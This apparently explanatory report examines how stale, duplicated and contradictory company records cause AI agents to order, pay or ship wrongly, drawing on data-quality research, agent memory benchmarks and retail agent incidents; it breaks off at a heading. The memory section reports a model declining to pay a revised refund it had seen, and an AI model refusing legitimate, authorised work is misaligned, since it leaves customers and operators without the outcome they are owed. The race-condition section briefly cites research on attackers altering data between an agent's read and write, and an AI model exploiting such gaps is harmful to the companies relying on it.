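# Stale and inconsistent company data as a cause of wrong actions by AI agents

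## Company records and the agents that act on them

Companies keep records of what parts cost, where customers live and which bank account belongs to each supplier. At any moment some of these records are wrong, because the facts have changed since someone entered them or because two departments described the same thing differently. Until recently, a person usually read a record and decided what to do with it. Companies now also let AI systems act on records, so a wrong record can lead to an order, a payment or a deletion without a person reviewing it first.

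In an invented example, a maker of ventilation units uses an AI agent to restock filter cartridges. The agent compares two suppliers. The price list on file for the first shows €18.40 per cartridge, and the second charges €21.00, so the agent orders 400 from the first. But the first supplier replaced its price list last month, and the cartridge now costs €23.10. The supplier emailed the new list to a buyer who has since changed jobs, and nobody loaded it into the purchasing system. The company pays €840 more than the second supplier would have charged, although the agent chose correctly between the two prices it had.

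### How an agent reaches the data

"Agent" here means a language model that calls tools in a loop and can change things outside the conversation. A language model on its own only produces text, so developers give it a list of tools, each with a name and a description of the inputs it takes. To use a tool, the model writes a tool call, a short structured request, for instance for the price of part 7731. Ordinary software runs the request and adds the result to the model's context, the text it works from. The model then writes the next call and repeats this until the task is finished.

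Agents use tool calls both to read company records and to act on them. Vishwakarma, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Help You at Work?*, built a simulated company for testing agents. One task is to create a code repository and notify the user's manager. The agent needs one tool to create the repository, another to read employee records and a third to send the email. If the employee record still lists last year's manager, the first two calls succeed but the email goes to the wrong person.

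How company data reaches an agent depends on the data's form. *Beyond Document Retrieval* (Ahmed, 2026) contrasts two questions that an employee might put to a company's agent. The first is about the return policy, which is written in a document. Developers usually handle this kind of question with retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which fetches documents and places them in the model's context before it answers. Software first cuts the documents into chunks and converts each chunk into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then converts the question in the same way, finds the chunks whose numbers are closest, and copies them into the context. How close a chunk is in meaning to the question has little to do with its age, so last year's return policy, which may differ from this year's by one sentence, will also be a close match.

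Ahmed's second question is how many open orders a certain customer has. No document holds the answer, so the agent has to write a database query to compute it. If the agent picks the wrong table or identifier, the query returns a wrong number without an error message.

Many agents also keep notes from earlier sessions. If an agent writes down a price in March and someone corrects the database in April, the agent's notes still contain the March price in June.

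### Why one fact sits in so many places

The simulated company of Vishwakarma and colleagues gives some idea of the sprawl. It has about 30,000 sales and customer records, 4,500 emails, 3,000 chat conversations, a personnel system, support tickets, internal blog posts and 24 policy documents. A real company of any size has more, and the same fact turns up in several of them. (The simulation is kinder than reality in one respect: its builders processed the data for consistency, so it mostly tests whether an agent can find the right record, and much less what the agent does when two records disagree.)

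In principle, each kind of fact has a system of record, which the company treats as authoritative. This might be the personnel software for salaries and the accounting software for invoices. Records that nearly every system uses, such as those of customers, suppliers and products, are known as master data. For example, the web shop, the warehouse, the sales team and the finance department all need product prices. Each of their programs tends to keep its own copy, because querying the system of record every time would be slow, or because the programs came from different vendors and cannot easily exchange data.

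Many companies update copies of their data with a job that runs overnight, so a price changed at nine in the morning does not reach the web shop until after midnight. If the job fails, queries to the copy continue to return old data. Mergers add a second customer list with different numbering and spelling conventions.

People also introduce errors when they enter data, sometimes because of how the software is designed. According to *A Catalog of Data Errors* (Bhadauria, Harmouch and colleagues, 2026), a form that requires a middle name may collect placeholder values from people who do not have one.

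*Data Cleaning* (Rahm and Do, 2000) attributes much of the disagreement between company systems to separate groups developing, deploying and maintaining them to serve separate needs. Its example uses two customer tables. Customer 11 in the first table is Kristen Smith of 2 Hurley Pl, and client 493 in the second is Kris L. Smith of 2 Hurley Place, presumably the same woman. The number 24 belongs to Christian Smith in the first table and to Christoph Smith, who lives in a different city, in the second. An agent that takes the number 24 from one system and looks it up in the other will find the wrong person's account.

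Rahm and Do also advise companies to send corrected data back to the systems it came from. If a company skips this step, its reporting database may have the right address while its shipping system still has the wrong one. An agent will then ship to the right address only if a developer connected it to the reporting database.

### Payload and metadata

In the filter case, the €18.40 price was in the right currency and believable in size. Recognizing that it was out of date required knowing when the price list took effect and that a newer one existed.

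*SARC-DQ* (Besanson, 2026), a working paper on purchasing agents, separates a record into two channels. The payload is the values themselves, such as the price. The metadata is information about the record, including its date, source and version. Besanson observes that a price 120 days out of date is as well formed as a fresh one, and nothing in the payload shows that it is old.

Many tools return only the value requested, without metadata such as the date it took effect. A developer who writes a price lookup tool will naturally have it return a price. The "valid from" date may be in the next column of the database and never enter the model's context. A more capable model does not help much here, since it can reason only about what it receives. The developer can give the model the date by adding it to the tool's output.

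Here, "metadata" always means information about a record. Database researchers often use the word for the structure of a database (its table and column names, data types and rules), as Bhadauria and colleagues do.

### What counts as a defect

Research on data quality is much older than AI agents, and its central idea, fitness for use, came from the study of manufactured goods. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Wang and Strong (1996) define quality data as data that are fit for use by the people who use them. They thought that computer departments focused too narrowly on accuracy, so they surveyed users. In the first survey, 137 people who had used data at work listed 179 attributes that data might have. In the second, 355 business-school alumni rated the importance of 118 of these. Wang and Strong used statistical grouping to reduce the ratings to 20 dimensions, then had another 30 people sort the dimensions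 into categories. They kept 15 dimensions in four categories.

| Group | Dimensions |
|---|---|
| Intrinsic | Believability, accuracy, objectivity, reputation |
| Contextual | Added value, relevancy, timeliness, completeness, appropriate amount |
| Representational | Interpretability, ease of understanding, consistent representation, concise representation |
| Accessibility | Accessibility, access security |

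Wang and Strong put timeliness, by which they mean the age of the data, in the contextual group, so whether a record is too old depends on the task. A five-week-old price is good enough for next year's budget but may not be for a binding order. A single quality score for the whole database would hide the fact that the same record can be fit for one agent and unfit for another.

One of the dimensions they dropped was traceability, which means that a user can follow a piece of data to its origin and verify it. It ranked eleventh of the 20 in importance, and the people sorting the cards could not agree on where it belonged. Perhaps office workers in the 1990s needed it less than an agent does, since they often knew where a figure came from or whom to ask, while an agent has only what its tools return.

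Unlike Wang and Strong, who asked what users want, Rahm and Do classified data problems by where they arise. They separated problems within a single source from those that appear only when a company combines several. They also separated schema problems, which a better rule in the database would have prevented, from problems in the contents, which no such rule could prevent. A birth date in the thirteenth month is a schema problem, and so is an employee assigned to department 127 when no such department exists. But if the record shows department 17, which does exist, and the employee belongs in another, a database rule would not catch the error. The old filter price is an error of this kind. Combining sources adds further problems, for instance when one system reports sales as of yesterday and another as of last week.

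*A Taxonomy of Dirty Data* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2003) sorts 33 types of defect by what someone reading the data would find, which is missing data, wrong data, or non-standard representations of the same data. Bhadauria and colleagues consider the taxonomy useful as a list of names but think it does not define them fully enough. They also object that some entries, such as the "lost update", are software faults that can lead to data errors rather than data errors themselves. Their own catalog groups 35 types, including outdated data, as missing, incorrect or redundant.

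The catalog's formal notation shows why wrong values are hard to detect, a difficulty that the older lists leave implicit. If *v* is the value stored in a field and *M* is the value the field should have, given the real world, then the stored value is wrong when *v* ≠ *M*. The database contains *v* but not *M*, so a program that sees only the table cannot check whether they differ. It can look for signs of error, which Bhadauria and colleagues call error indicators and distinguish from errors themselves. One employee in their example database earns 205,000, while the others earn between 40,000 and 80,000. The salary looks like a typing error but is correct, because the man is head of security. A stale price, conversely, is an error with no indicator in the payload.

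The catalog covers only database tables, but agents also read contracts, policies and emails. It also avoids "contradiction" as a category because earlier authors used the word for different things. Here, a contradiction means two records or documents about the same thing that cannot both be true.

### How common defects are

Besanson argues that bad data is widespread, citing among other measurements that 47% of newly created records contain a critical error and that web sources conflict on about 70% of items. Both figures come from real counts but are easy to misread.

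The 47% figure comes from Tadhg Nagle, Thomas Redman and David Sammon, who first published it in *Harvard Business Review* in 2017. The peer-reviewed version, *Assessing data quality* (2020), covers 75 assessments collected over two years. It counts a score as acceptable if at least 97% of records are free of error, and only 3% of the scores met that standard. The method is named after Friday afternoon because it is simple enough to do then. According to *Only 3% of companies have data that passes quality standards tests* in Becker's Hospital Review, each manager chose 10 to 15 important fields and pulled the records of the department's last 100 units of work. The manager's team then marked the obvious errors and counted the records that had none.

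A record therefore fails if any one of its 10 to 15 fields is wrong. As a rough estimate, if errors are independent and equally likely in every field, a 47% failure rate corresponds to errors in about 4 to 6% of fields. An agent that needs a whole customer record to be correct would face a failure rate of roughly 47%, while an agent that reads one price would face roughly 4 to 6%. Besanson takes the published figures, which include companies' own estimates that 17 to 32% of their data is inaccurate, as a sign that test rates of 2 to 20% are modest. By this estimate, 5% would be about ordinary for a single field and 20% rather high.

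The count also provides little evidence about stale records, because it covered newly created records, which had hardly had time to age, and errors that a team could spot by reading. A team reading a record would usually not notice that a price in it had changed the week before.

The sample was not random either. According to KMWorld's *Data quality goes mainstream*, the participants were managers on executive training courses, from companies and government agencies. Irish Management Institute's *Only 3% of Companies' Data Meets Basic Quality Standards* describes them as 75 chief executives of Irish companies, which is hard to reconcile with KMWorld's description. Redman also heads a firm that advises companies on data quality, according to the author's note to Redman (2016). The number still has some value because it comes from people checking their own department's work, and because, as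 the 2020 article notes, very few studies have measured the level of data quality inside organizations.

The 70% figure comes from public websites. For *Truth Finding on the Deep Web* (2015), Li, Dong and colleagues collected data in 2011 on 1,000 stocks from 55 sites and on 1,200 flights from 38 sites. They chose these subjects because they expected the data to be clean. They matched differently named columns by hand and ignored small differences, such as ten minutes in a departure time. Even so, the sites gave more than one value for 83% of the stock items and 39% of the flight items. The combined figure is about 70% because there were more than twice as many stock items as flight items.

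One site, StockSmart, accounts for a good part of the conflict. It stopped refreshing its data on June 1 and was still serving the old data in July. Without StockSmart, the share of stock items in conflict falls from 83% to 63%, and the combined figure falls to roughly 56%. A company database does the same thing when its nightly update fails and it keeps returning old data.

Li and colleagues also checked a small sample of conflicts by hand, 25 items for each subject, to find the causes. For stocks, out-of-date data explained 34% of the inconsistency, and ambiguity about what a column meant explained 46%. For example, one site's dividend covered a quarter and another's a full year. For flights, 56% of the inconsistency was plain error and only 11% was out-of-date data. Sites also defined departure time differently, with most using the time the plane left the gate and some using the time it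 took off.

None of this gives a conflict rate for company systems, which are fewer and at least nominally under one management. But in companies, too, separate groups maintain separate copies of the data, which is what produced the conflicts here. The hand-checked sample also suggests that many disagreements between systems will turn out to be two correct answers to slightly different questions.

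### What the clerk supplied

Companies have functioned with records this unreliable partly because the people using the records did not fully trust them. Wang and Strong mention a large New York bank whose credit-risk database was only 60% complete, so everyone who used it had to double-check. This checking was part of how the bank worked, though it would not have appeared in any description of the database.

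A buyer with ten years at the ventilation company might have known that the filter supplier raises its prices every spring, noticed that €18.40 looked a little low, and phoned to check. The purchasing system has no field for such knowledge. When the company gives this step to an agent, the agent gets the price list and the power to order, but not the buyer's reasons for doubting the price.

Companies slowly capture some of that knowledge in written rules. *Data Quality Rule Generation with LLMs* (Glock, Wöß et al., 2026) describes how the Austrian postal service uses rule-based software to check addresses, since a missing street number or a confusion of the cities of Linz and Lienz can cause a delivery to fail. The software accepts any address that breaks no rule, so errors that no rule covers are found only after something has gone wrong downstream, and they recur until someone extends the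 rules. The paper also cites a finding that language models become much less accurate on real company data, partly because the tables are large and partly because the models lack internal knowledge. Newer models may well cope better with large tables, but no model can read knowledge that nobody wrote down.

Clerks also introduce and miss errors. People typed in the records behind the 47%, and many buyers would have ordered at €18.40 without checking. When a clerk who knows the right price corrects the order but not the price list, the business keeps running but the record stays wrong. After years of this, a company can end up with a process that looks automatic on paper but depends on undocumented corrections. A buyer who places a few orders a week will probably see the first surprising invoice before repeating the mistake many times, but an agent is fast enough to place hundreds of orders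 from the same list before that invoice arrives.

A company can restore some of the lost knowledge by having the tool return the date of the list along with the price, writing the spring price rise into the agent's instructions, and giving the agent a way to ask a buyer. To do so, it has to find out what the buyers were correcting, preferably before they leave.

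## Records that are out of date

A stale record, such as the €18.40 filter price, was correct when someone entered it but no longer is. A price that a clerk mistyped as €14.80 is a different defect, because it was wrong from the start. Checking the records against the original price list will expose the typing error but not the stale price, which still matches that list.

A record is stale if the fact it describes has changed since it was entered, regardless of the record's age. A stock level from twenty minutes ago may already be wrong, while a date of birth entered in 1998 is still right today.

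A copy can also be out of date while the system of record is correct, for example when an overnight update fails. An agent can then get the right value by querying the system of record. In the filter case, that query would still have returned €18.40, because the new price list had reached a mailbox but not the system of record.

### Two kinds of date

Database researchers distinguish valid time, the period when a fact was true in the world, from transaction time, the period when the database contained it. Suppose the filter supplier's new price took effect on May 4, the agent placed its order on June 3, and a clerk loaded the new price list on June 15.

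| Price | In force (valid time) | Shown as the current price (transaction time) |
|---|---|---|
| €18.40 | January 1 to May 3 | January 8 to June 14 |
| €23.10 | From May 4 | From June 15 |

From May 4 to June 14 the two columns disagree, and any order in those six weeks relied on the wrong price.

When the surprising invoice arrives, the company needs the valid time to find the price in force on June 3, which is what it owes, and the transaction time to find the price the agent saw that day, which explains the order. Many systems store only the current value and overwrite the old one. After the clerk overwrites the old price on June 15, the database shows only €23.10, and the agent seems to have picked the more expensive supplier for no reason.

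An agent can pick the wrong row if it confuses the date a price was recorded with the date it takes effect. The most recently recorded price may not apply yet, because a supplier may announce in October a price that starts in January. If a clerk corrects last year's price for an audit, the oldest price gets the newest "last modified" date. When a company moves to new software, the import may stamp every row with the date of the move. None of these dates shows when someone last compared the price with what the supplier charges.

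### Measuring timeliness

In 1998 Donald Ballou and three colleagues, among them Richard Wang of *Beyond Accuracy*, proposed a score for how timely a piece of data is:

timeliness = max(0, 1 − currency/volatility)^*s*

Currency is the age of the data when the user receives it, which is its age on entering the system plus the time it has spent there. Volatility is how long this kind of data stays valid, so a fact that changes slowly has high volatility, contrary to the everyday sense of the word. The score falls from 1 for brand-new data to 0 at the end of its shelf life, and the user sets the exponent *s* according to how much lateness matters for the task.

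If a price list was 10 days old when a clerk loaded it and has been in the system for 20 days, its currency is 30 days. If such prices stay valid for 50 days, the score with *s* = 1 is 1 − 30/50, or 0.4. With *s* = 2 it drops to 0.16, and with *s* = 0.5 it rises to 0.63.

The formula counts the delay before entry, which a "last modified" date does not include. But the 0.4 is not a probability, and the user has to know the shelf life in advance. Some supplier quotes state how long they are binding, but even then the score can mislead. With *s* = 1, a 90-day quote scores about 0.01 on day 89, when it is still fully correct. A value of *s* close to zero fixes this by keeping the score near 1 until the quote expires.

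A probabilistic measure instead estimates the chance that the record is still right. If a price has a probability *p* of changing on any given day, independently of other days, the probability that it has not changed after *n* days is (1 − *p*)^*n*. With a 2% daily chance of change, a price has about a 55% chance of being unchanged after 30 days (0.98^30) and about a 9% chance after 120 days, the age of the outdated price that Besanson mentions. A company that wanted to be 95% sure of such a price could not use one more than two days old. A rule that accepts any price under 30 days old would allow some with a 44% chance of having changed.

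A company can estimate *p* from its own price history, but the simple formula assumes that a change is equally likely every day. The filter supplier raises its prices every spring, so a February price is doubtful in April, while an April price is probably correct until the following year.

An average rate of change can also give a wrong estimate of how many prices are out of date. If half of a company's prices change at 4% a day and the other half never change, the average is again 2%, but about 50% of the prices are still right after 120 days, rather than the 9% expected if they all changed at 2% a day. Nearly all the fast-changing prices are wrong by then. Estimating a rate for each supplier or product group is therefore better than estimating one for the whole catalog.

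### Catalogs

Shopping agents buy from online catalogs, which are often copies of what shops list on their own sites. Amazon's Buy for Me, which began in April 2025, shows products from other companies' websites among Amazon's search results. When a customer confirms an order, an agent buys the product on the shop's site using the customer's address and payment details.

Modern Retail's *Brands are upset that ‘Buy For Me’ is featuring their products* (2026) reports that Angie Chua, founder of the Californian stationery company Bobo Design Studio, had never signed up for Buy For Me. In December 2025 she noticed unusual orders from an Amazon email address, many of them for products that were out of stock or that the company no longer sold. She canceled several orders and refunded the buyers. Amazon was still listing some items that were no longer on the company's own site.

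Some of the other listings had apparently been wrong from the start, rather than going out of date. Hitchcock Paper, a shop in Virginia, received orders for a stress ball it does not sell, according to Bizcommunity's *Online retailers push back against Amazon's Shop Direct*. One of Chua's vinyl stickers appeared on Amazon with a photograph of pants.

Amazon replied that it was still testing the program, that it had received positive feedback and that businesses could opt out by email. It says in its public guidance that it refreshes product information regularly. GeekWire adds that Amazon's system checks the brand's website to confirm an item's price and that it is in stock. The check's effect depends on when it runs, which Amazon did not specify in its replies to the press. If it runs when Amazon creates the listing, the item can sell out the next day. A check at the time of purchase should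 have stopped most of the orders that Chua described.

The evidence consists of complaints from shop owners and includes no failure rate. Many of the owners mainly objected that Amazon had listed them without asking. By November 2025, Buy for Me covered more than 500,000 products, up from about 65,000 at launch, so even a small share of stale listings would have produced many complaints.

In March 2026 Amazon began to accept product feeds, which let merchants update their catalog, prices and stock in real time. By then Shop Direct, the program that includes Buy for Me, listed over 100 million products from more than 400,000 merchants. Amazon was expanding Shop Direct again in October, according to PYMNTS's *Amazon Expands Shop Direct Catalog to Keep Shoppers Off AI Shopping Agents* (2026). A feed removes the delay between the merchant's system and Amazon's copy, but if the stock level in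 the merchant's system is wrong, the copy will be wrong too. Amazon presumably still relies on reading the websites of shops that send no feed.

OpenAI had the same kind of data problem with Instant Checkout, which it launched in September 2025 to let people buy products inside ChatGPT. In March 2026 it moved purchases back to retailers' own apps and websites. CNBC reported that the feature had not always shown real-time information on items, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI and Google Refine Early AI Commerce Strategies*. The research firm Forrester wrote in *Power Couple OpenAI + Amazon May Have Just Won Consumer Agentic Commerce* that the feature did not show inventory availability at all.

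But poor stock data was probably not the main reason for the retreat. OpenAI said the first version lacked flexibility. Modern Retail's *What went wrong with ChatGPT’s Instant Checkout* (2026) describes weak sales and retailers who wanted to keep control of their customers. Etsy sold little through the feature. A Walmart executive said that products for sale inside the chatbot had conversion rates three times lower than those that required clicking through to a website. Shoppers disliked paying for one item at a time because they feared that five items would arrive in five boxes.

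Only about a dozen Shopify sellers were selling through AI tools, according to Retail Systems' *OpenAI to pivot from ‘Instant Checkout’ ChatGPT feature months after launch*. Value Added Resource's *OpenAI Hits Pause on “Buy in ChatGPT”* cites a report by The Information that lists sales tax, fraud detection and real-time stock updates among the difficulties, so perfect stock data would have solved only one of these problems.

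Other companies nevertheless took steps to use current data. In the same month, Google changed its shopping platform to load real-time product data, aiming to prevent pricing errors and orders for out-of-stock goods. Instacart's ChatGPT app sends shoppers to Instacart's own website to pay, which the company says lets it use current stock and prices.

### The agent's own notes

An agent's saved notes usually have no source of corrections like the feed a merchant can send Amazon. The fact that makes a note obsolete often comes up in a conversation about something else.

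*STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) presents a test of this problem. In one example, a user tells an assistant about cycling to work every day and months later mentions a broken leg. The user doesn't mention cycling the second time, but a bicycle route would now be a poor answer to a question about commuting. The paper calls this an implicit conflict. In some scenarios the two remarks concern the same attribute, as when a user who lived in Seattle sets up utilities for a new apartment in Portland. In others, such as the broken leg, a change in one attribute undermines a belief about another.

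A language model generated the pairs of remarks, an automated judge rejected pairs in which the conflict was too obvious, and human experts reviewed and edited the rest. Chao and colleagues then placed each pair in a chat history of up to 150,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), most of it unrelated conversation. They used 400 scenarios and probed each in three ways:

- State resolution: a direct question about whether the old fact still holds, such as whether the user still cycles to work.
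- Premise resistance: a request that takes the old fact for granted, such as a maintenance plan for the bicycle "since the user rides a bike every day".
- Implicit policy adaptation: an ordinary request that mentions neither remark, such as a commuting plan for the week.

The table shows the percentage of answers that passed. CUPMem is Chao and colleagues' prototype memory system, running on the small model GPT-4o-mini.

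| System | Same attribute: direct / premise / ordinary request | Different attribute: direct / premise / ordinary request | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92 / 30 / 71 | 69 / 14 / 55 | 55.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76 / 4 / 39 | 42 / 3.5 / 23 | 31.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 35 / 2 / 29 | 9 / 2 / 17 | 15.7 |
| CUPMem | 91 / 78 / 32 | 89 / 75 / 43 | 68.0 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 55.2%, the highest of the existing models. It usually recognized an outdated fact when asked about it directly, but it often went along with a request that assumed the fact was still true. This matters in companies because requests tend to contain assumptions. An employee who asks an agent to send the spare parts "to the Hamburg warehouse as usual" assumes that the warehouse is still open.

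Some of the scoring is debatable. A bicycle can need maintenance while its owner has a broken leg, so a model that simply writes the plan has not clearly failed. In another example, a user who lived in Portland mentions finding a bark scorpion in a boot during dry heat, and the model is expected to infer that the user has moved, but the user might be on vacation. The drop from 92% on direct questions to 71% on ordinary requests is harder to attribute to scoring, because there the model can act on the new fact without correcting the user. The models date from March 2026 or earlier and the conversations are about private life, so current models working on company data may do better.

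Memory software, which selects and stores notes for the model, did not solve the problem. Chao and colleagues examined LightMem, the best of the five existing systems they tested. It retrieved the new information for 77.5% of the direct and premise questions, but it had rarely updated the old notes when that information arrived. Although it found the old note among its three closest matches in 60.5% of cases, it marked only 3.3% of those notes for an update, so the old notes stayed in memory alongside the new ones. CUPMem instead checks whether an old note still holds when new information arrives, and marks it as stale if not. This raised GPT-4o-mini's score from 8.7% to 68.0%, with large gains on direct questions and in resistance to false premises. Even with CUPMem, GPT-4o-mini did worse than Gemini 3.1 Pro on ordinary requests.

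Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026), in *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, tested how an outdated fact affects a model's answers when the current fact is also present. They gave two small open models 74 questions, each with four numbered statements, and told the models that higher-numbered statements were newer and replaced lower-numbered ones. When the newest fact appeared with three unrelated statements, both models answered every question correctly. When they replaced one unrelated statement with the obsolete version of the fact, accuracy fell to 44.6% for Qwen2.5-7B and 87.8% for Qwen3-14B. In every error, the model gave the obsolete answer.

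The test facts were invented, however, and the obsolete version often agreed with common knowledge. In one question, the older statement correctly named Pierre Beaumarchais as the author of *The Marriage of Figaro*, and the newer one named Thomas Kyd. Some of the errors may therefore come from what the models learned in training. Training would not favor an outdated part price in the same way, so the effect could be smaller with company records.

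Agents that use tools make the same mistake in their actions. Mishra and Mishra (2026), in *When Does Memory Help?*, gave agents tasks such as paying a refund after the customer had agreed to an amount in one session and revised it in a later one. Agents that searched a store of past sessions by similarity of meaning succeeded in 30 to 95% of these tasks, depending on the model and the type of work. Agents succeeded in 70 to 100% when they used a store that overwrites the old value or a summary that a model rewrites after each session. When GPT-4.1 mini used the searchable store, it had the correct value in its context in 55 cases but acted on it in only 30 of them. The automatic scoring probably missed a few cases where the agent used the value in a different format.

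Claude Opus 4.8, one of the newer models, failed for another reason. Given the full history, it sometimes quoted the revised refund and then declined to pay it, because the only evidence for the change was its own earlier messages repeating what the customer had said. An agent can know the latest value without knowing whether anyone authorized it. Mishra and Mishra consider the refusal arguably correct for a real company.

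Overwriting an old note also loses information, because the note remains true as history. After a customer moves, the old address still shows where earlier parcels went. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, keep the old note, mark it as superseded, and update the notes that depend on it. If a hotel sells out, the note that it has rooms is superseded, a recommendation based on that note needs checking, and a booking plan based on the recommendation is kept only as history. On a test of 300 questions, switching off these linked updates raised the number of wrong answers from 3 to 11, but the difference was not statistically significant. Wang and colleagues also supplied the links between notes by hand, whereas a company's agent would have to work them out.

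An agent may also inherit someone else's notes, each linked to its original record. *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (Nakayashiki, 2026) tests whether agents follow those links. In one scenario, the agent inherits six short notes about purchasing. One says to avoid a cheap supplier because its deliveries are unreliable, but the linked record shows that deliveries were reliable in two later quarters. The agent is allowed to open only two records before it decides.

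Agents rarely chose the record behind the prohibition as one of the two they opened. In a companion scenario about discounts, which Nakayashiki ran with six recent models from Anthropic and OpenAI, they opened that record 20% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice. When the note contained the same positive evidence but no prohibition, they opened its record 67% of the time. About three in four decisions followed the outdated rule. The models could use the correction when they saw it, but they usually did not look for it. In a corrected run of the supplier scenario, agents decided in line with the current record in 36 of 150 cases when they chose what to open, and in 146 of 150 when Nakayashiki made sure that the relevant record was one of the two.

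The neglect depended on how few records agents could open. In the discount scenario, agents that could open four of the six records opened the relevant one 89% of the time. Adding the date of the latest source record to every note did not clearly change what agents opened, so supplying metadata may not be enough. Telling agents to prioritize notes that state a limit on one of the options worked much better. All the rules in these tests were outdated prohibitions, which made the company miss an opportunity. An outdated permission, such as a supplier's lapsed safety approval, could do more damage, and the experiments do not show whether agents would check it more often.

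### Between reading and writing

A record can also go out of date while the agent is using it. In a read-to-write race, an agent reads a value, another person or program changes it, and the agent then writes something based on the old value. Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem.

Suppose a sales agent handles a request for five pumps:

1. It queries the warehouse system, which correctly returns five in stock.
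2. It confirms delivery of five pumps to the customer.

If a colleague sells two pumps after the agent reads the stock record but before it promises them to a customer, the agent commits to pumps the company no longer has. Both tool calls succeed. Checking the record's date when the agent read it would not have helped, because the record was still correct then.

Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, looked for openings of this kind in AgentDojo, a set of test tasks for agents in banking, travel, workplace chat and office work. They kept 66 tasks that needed at least two tool calls, and judged by hand that 56 of them had a step relying on something the agent had read earlier that could have changed since. The 56 are tasks where a race was possible, whether or not one happened. They were mainly concerned with attackers who change the data on purpose, but an ordinary sale has the same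 effect.

The likelihood of a race depends on how fast the data changes and how long the agent takes. In the chat tasks, Lilienthal and Hong measured an average of 1.7 seconds between the two calls. A price with a 2% daily chance of change has about a one in 2.5 million chance of changing in that time. For the stock level of a product that sells about once a minute, the chance is nearly 3%. Companies can shorten the time between the calls or have the database reject a write if the record has changed since the read.

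The gap is much longer when an agent reads a price at the start of a long task and orders at the end, because the old price stays in its context. Human approval can lengthen the gap further. If an agent prepares an order on Friday and a manager approves it on Monday, there is a 6% chance that the same price has changed, and the manager still sees Friday's price.

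## Records that are duplicated or contradict each other

The €18.40 filter price was a defect in a single record. Other defects show up only when someone compares two records. Suppose a wholesaler has entered the same customer twice, once through its web shop and once through a salesperson. Customers 2210 and 5873 are both Northgate Fabrication, but nothing in the database links these duplicate records, so the wholesaler's software counts them as two customers.

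Records contradict each other when they give different values for the same fact. The wholesaler's finance and sales systems both list customer 301 under that number, so the records are clearly for the same customer. But finance shows a credit limit of $50,000 and sales shows $80,000, and at most one of them is right.

Duplication and contradiction can occur separately. Northgate's two records may both be correct, if one has the office address and the other the warehouse address. Customer 301's records contradict each other but are not duplicates, because the shared number links them. A single record can also contradict itself, and Glock and colleagues use the word for an address whose postal code and city are both valid but do not belong together. A database cannot prevent this by allowing only one city per postal code, since the Austrian code 4232 covers nine municipalities.

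Duplicate records need to be linked, but when records contradict each other, someone has to find out which value is true. Software that compares texts by similarity has trouble telling the two cases apart, because "the limit is $50,000" and "the limit is $80,000" are nearly the same sentence. In a test cited by Zhang (2026) in *Reliable Agentic Data Systems*, an agent memory of this kind scored 0.59 at separating contradicted facts from duplicates, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

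### Matching records

To find duplicates, a program has to estimate whether two records describe the same entity when no shared number settles it. Fellegi and Sunter, in *Theory for Record Linkage*, set out the standard method in 1969, while working at Canada's national statistics bureau. It uses two probabilities for each field:

- *m* is the probability that the field agrees if the records belong to the same entity. Typing errors and changes of address keep it below 1.
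- *u* is the probability that the field agrees if they belong to different entities. It is small for fields with many possible values, such as phone numbers.

A field that agrees adds log2(*m*/*u*) to the pair's score. A field that disagrees adds log2((1 − *m*)/(1 − *u*)), which is normally negative, and a missing field adds nothing. Here is the calculation for Northgate's two records, with invented probabilities:

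| Field | Result | *m* | *u* | Ratio | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company name | Agrees | 0.90 | 0.0001 | 9,000 | +13.1 |
| ZIP code | Agrees | 0.90 | 0.002 | 450 | +8.8 |
| Street | Differs | 0.80 | 0.001 | 0.20 | −2.3 |
| Phone | Differs | 0.60 | 0.00001 | 0.40 | −1.3 |
| Total | | | | | +18.3 |

Each point doubles the odds of a match, so 18.3 points multiply them by more than 300,000. But if the wholesaler has 10,000 customer records with 500 pairs of duplicates among them, only one in 100,000 of the roughly 50 million possible pairs is a match, which is a prior of −16.6 points. Adding the two gives 1.7 points, or odds of about 3.2 to 1, a probability of 76%.

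Most pairs are clearer than this. Real World Data Science's *Deduplicating and linking large datasets using Splink* (2023) gives an example of a pair that scores 94%, but notes that most would end up very close to 0 or 1. For unclear pairs, Fellegi and Sunter allow a third decision, "possible link", besides "link" and "non-link". A company chooses how many wrong and missed links it can tolerate, and these choices fix two thresholds. Fellegi and Sunter proved that for any such choice, their rule leaves the fewest pairs undecided. If the wholesaler links pairs above 95% and rejects those below 20%, a clerk has to review Northgate's pair.

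Adding the weights is correct only if the fields go wrong independently. When a company moves, its street and phone number often change together, so the table may count one move twice as evidence against a match. It can also overcount evidence for a match, since a parent company and its subsidiary may share a name and a ZIP code just because they are related.

Comparing every pair of records in a large file takes too long, so programs compare records only within blocks, such as all customers in one ZIP code. If a clerk had mistyped the ZIP code in one of Northgate's records, the program would never have compared the pair.

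The UK Ministry of Justice uses the method to link people's records across courts, prisons and probation, and one of the court systems alone holds 19.6 million records, according to the ministry's *Splink Master Record*. The software usually links any pair that scores above a threshold automatically. The ministry has people label a sample of pairs for comparison, but it does not treat their labels as the truth, because a person looking at two records cannot be sure either whether they belong to the same individual.

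### Golden records and wrong merges

Once a company has linked its duplicate records, it often merges them into a golden record, a single record that represents the real entity. Where the duplicates differ, the company uses a survivorship rule to choose which value to keep. Common rules keep the newest value, the value from the most trusted system, the most complete value, or the value that most of the records share.

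All of these methods can choose the wrong value. The newest date may come from a software migration rather than a real update. If the program chooses field by field, it can combine the street from one record with the ZIP code from another and produce an address that doesn't exist. Some fields should also keep more than one value, since Northgate may answer both phone numbers.

Matching can miss a duplicate or merge two different customers into one record. If it misses a duplicate, the company still has all its data and can link the records later. A wrong merge is harder to fix because both customers' new orders and payments accumulate under one number, and anyone separating them months later has to work out which customer each entry belongs to.

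A wrong merge is also harder to notice. *Time and Space* (2026), a paper on memory for personal agents, describes a family in which "mom" can mean the user's mother or mother-in-law. If the software picks one too early, the wrong link looks just like a correct one. The paper's system keeps both candidates until two separate pieces of evidence show which one is meant. A bank transfer marked "mom living expenses" is not enough, since either woman could have received it.

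Companies could make wrong merges reversible by keeping the original records and storing the link between them separately. Zhang observes that most merges overwrite the original records. Ministry of Justice staff undo merges by hand, and the ministry can record an override so that the same linkage error does not return. Without an override, the matching program could presumably merge the same two people again the next time it runs.

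### The credit case

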